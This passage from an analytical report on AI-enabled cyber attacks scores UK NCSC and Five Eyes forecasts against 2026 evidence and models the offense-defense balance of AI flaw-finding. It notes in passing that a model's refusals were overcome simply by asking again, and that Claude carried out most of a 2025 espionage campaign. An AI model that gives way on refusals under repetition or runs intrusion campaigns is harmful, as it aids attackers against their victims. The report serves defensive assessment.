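Price may matter to attackers as much as a model's ability. At advertised prices, a full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far on The Last Ones, but an attacker could try about 70 targets with it for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

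### What the agencies predicted

British intelligence assessments use fixed terms for probabilities. "Almost certain" means at least about 95%, "highly likely" about 80–90%, "likely" about 55–75%, a "realistic possibility" about 40–50% and "unlikely" about 25–35%. A forecaster who uses these terms well can still expect to be wrong sometimes, because about three in ten events rated "unlikely" should happen.

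The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. The NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) and little with lateral movement. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. It assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI.

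In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* shifted the emphasis to software flaws. The NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted work on finding and exploiting them. It also predicted a "digital divide" between organisations that kept up and a large number that didn't. It rated fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027, and added that "technical surprise is likely".

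The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning on 22 June 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), the agencies wrote that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". Some coverage exaggerated this, such as CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, which turned the warning into a prediction that AI would defeat security systems.

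The NCSC's latest forecasts, which run to 2028, appeared in its annual review in November 2026, alongside a separate NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (Constantin, 2026) reports two predictions from the review that the NCSC rated "highly likely": attackers will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations.

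### How the forecasts have done

In the table, "too early" means the NCSC expected something sooner than it happened, and "too late" means it happened sooner than the NCSC expected.

| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks | Nobody has measured how many attacks would have happened without AI | Untestable |
| January 2024: advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | The first known large AI-run espionage campaign took place in 2025 | Met |
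| January 2024: novices will get moderate help with malicious software and exploits | Novices using chatbots from August 2025 still struggled with hard puzzles | Possibly too early |
| January 2024: AI will give capable attackers little help with lateral movement | Claude did most of the work in the 2025 campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | Probably too late |
| May 2025: finding and exploiting flaws will be the most significant development | Models have found thousands of real flaws, and suppliers are issuing record numbers of repairs | Met |
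| May 2025: AI tools will spread to more attackers | Criminals and at least six tracked groups have used ARTEX | Met |
| May 2025: fully automated, advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027 | Models took over Zero Energy unaided, but no confirmed real attack matches this | Too late for tests, correct so far for real attacks |
| June 2026: assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months | AI-assisted attacks rose markedly from September | Met |

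Whether the NCSC's forecast on automated attacks has held depends on what it meant by "development". If it meant that someone would have a system capable of such an attack, Zero Energy comes very close, although the models started inside the network. If it meant that attackers would have and use such a system, the forecast still holds. The JADEPUFFER ransomware attack ran largely by itself, but it began with a publicly known flaw, so it was hardly advanced. Even when an event forecast as "unlikely" does happen, that is only weak evidence against the forecaster.

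The NCSC's prediction about novices is one of the few that may have been too early. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which people had eight hours and the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. Novices and technically trained people both found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult. Users without security expertise can now solve all of those puzzles with AI agents. The chatbots may still have helped novices with easier work, so the NCSC wasn't clearly wrong, but the large change came after the period its prediction covered.

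The NCSC's emphasis on social engineering in 2024 is hard to assess. Email phishing accounted for only 6% of the break-ins Mandiant investigated in 2025, far behind software flaws, which suggests the emphasis was misplaced. But AI could have made each phishing email more convincing even as attackers came to rely on other ways in.

The Five Eyes warning of change within "months" had no clear deadline, so how accurate it seems depends on when someone checks it. In September, before reports of the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks, it could have looked alarmist.

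The forecasts for 2028 aren't due yet, but the one about states may already be close to true. Several state-linked groups used ARTEX in 2026, though "routinely" is too vague for us to tell when the forecast has come true. In June, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported the NCSC's view that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. AI-driven attacks on neglected systems became common within months, so 2028 now seems very cautious.

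The review also predicts that hostile groups will mostly use AI to extend existing techniques rather than to find new flaws, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). A week earlier, governments and companies had hurried to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of websites. The forecast concerns what attackers will usually do, so this doesn't contradict it. But it shows that AI can find new flaws, so attackers who rely on old ones will do so by choice or because they lack access to the best models.

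### Whether forecasts based on tests did better

The NCSC's assessments of 2024 and 2025 drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Neither mentions results from test networks. They correctly predicted that attackers would mostly speed up familiar methods, which AISI's task results could not have shown. They were less accurate about how soon AI could carry out an attack without help.

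The Five Eyes warning drew more on artificial tests. AISI writes that the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April prompted international warnings, and the agencies issued theirs two months later. Their warning was more accurate about the speed of change than the earlier assessments, but the forecast was much easier to make because it came after the jump in capability and covered only a period of months.

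Estimates based entirely on tests also understated the pace of progress. The mid-2025 estimate of a doubling time of about five months, from what Peters called a rough research note, was closer to later results than AISI's estimate of eight months that November. The models of spring 2026 arrived sooner than either trend implied. Test results were still useful because they showed steady, rapid growth when the NCSC's written judgements gave no rate.

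*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) tries to turn test scores into estimates of real harm. Human experts, and language models imitating experts, judged how a given score on two benchmarks would change particular factors in an attack. The researchers then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor thousands of times and shows the range of possible outcomes. In a simple case,

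expected loss = number of attacks × chance of success × loss per success

The study found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets. If AI raised the number of attacks by half and the chance of success from 4% to 6%, the expected loss would be 2.25 times as large. Converting a score into a real chance of success depends on judgement, however, and researchers can't check the conversion because nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks.

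Zero Energy is the clearest example of people misjudging the pace of progress despite having excellent test data. Its builders had seen Mythos Preview complete their earlier range in April, yet they expected it to be much longer before a model completed the new one. AISI's chief executive gave no date by which he had expected a model to succeed, so the size of the error is unknown.

Part of the problem may be how long tests take to build. Zero Energy took five months, and at AISI's February rate, horizons double in slightly less than that. A range designed to be twice as hard as the best models could manage would have been within reach of newer models by the time it opened. To keep it difficult for longer, AISI would have had to design it for the following year's models, using a trend that had already underestimated progress.

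### Whether more AI eventually favours defence

Most of these forecasts cover two or three years and leave open who will benefit in the long run. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They modelled ground invasions and attacks through software flaws, and found that in both cases growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

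A simple version of the argument about software shows why. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those that it finds and the defender misses:

usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

If the attacker and defender each have an independent chance p of finding each of 100 flaws, the attacker has on average 9 usable ones when p is 10%, 25 when p is 50%, and 9 again when p is 90%. At first, better searching mostly reveals flaws that the other side hasn't noticed, but eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving few for the attacker to use.

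The argument assumes that both sides improve together, but some defenders get the best AI models months before most attackers do. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If each side finds 50% of them independently, attackers have 25 that defenders have missed. That number falls to 5 if defenders find 90%, but rises to 45 if attackers find 90% and a defender without good tools finds only 50%. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore helps defenders only if they use it to search for flaws.

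The most doubtful assumption is that defenders repair whatever they find. If they repair only a share r, the formula becomes

usable flaws = N × p × (1 − rp)

By November 2026, maintainers had repaired about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At that repair rate (r = 0.12), better searching by both sides helps the attacker, whose usable flaws rise from about 47 to 80 as p rises from 50% to 90%. In this model, the number of usable flaws never falls as searching improves if defenders repair half or fewer of the flaws they find. The repair rate will probably rise, but the later phase that favours defence won't arrive until repairs keep up with discoveries.

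The number of flaws isn't fixed either. Developers who use AI to write more code may add flaws faster than anyone removes them, or they may use it to catch flaws before release, as Google's Big Sleep did with SQLite. Attackers and defenders often use similar AI models, so their searches may not be independent. If both tend to find the same flaws, a defender who searches first leaves the attacker fewer flaws than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out stolen passwords and careless configuration, which played a large part in the attacks of 2026.

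The NCSC's view that defenders keep a structural advantage fits the later phase of the argument, and Chismon's warning that attackers can use agents more freely fits the earlier one. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the world's software, or therefore exactly where the turning point is. One sign of it would be a stronger model finding fewer flaws than its predecessor in a program whose developers had already fixed those the predecessor found. In 2026, Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than Opus 4.6 had, which suggests that even one of the world's most carefully examined programs had not reached that point.
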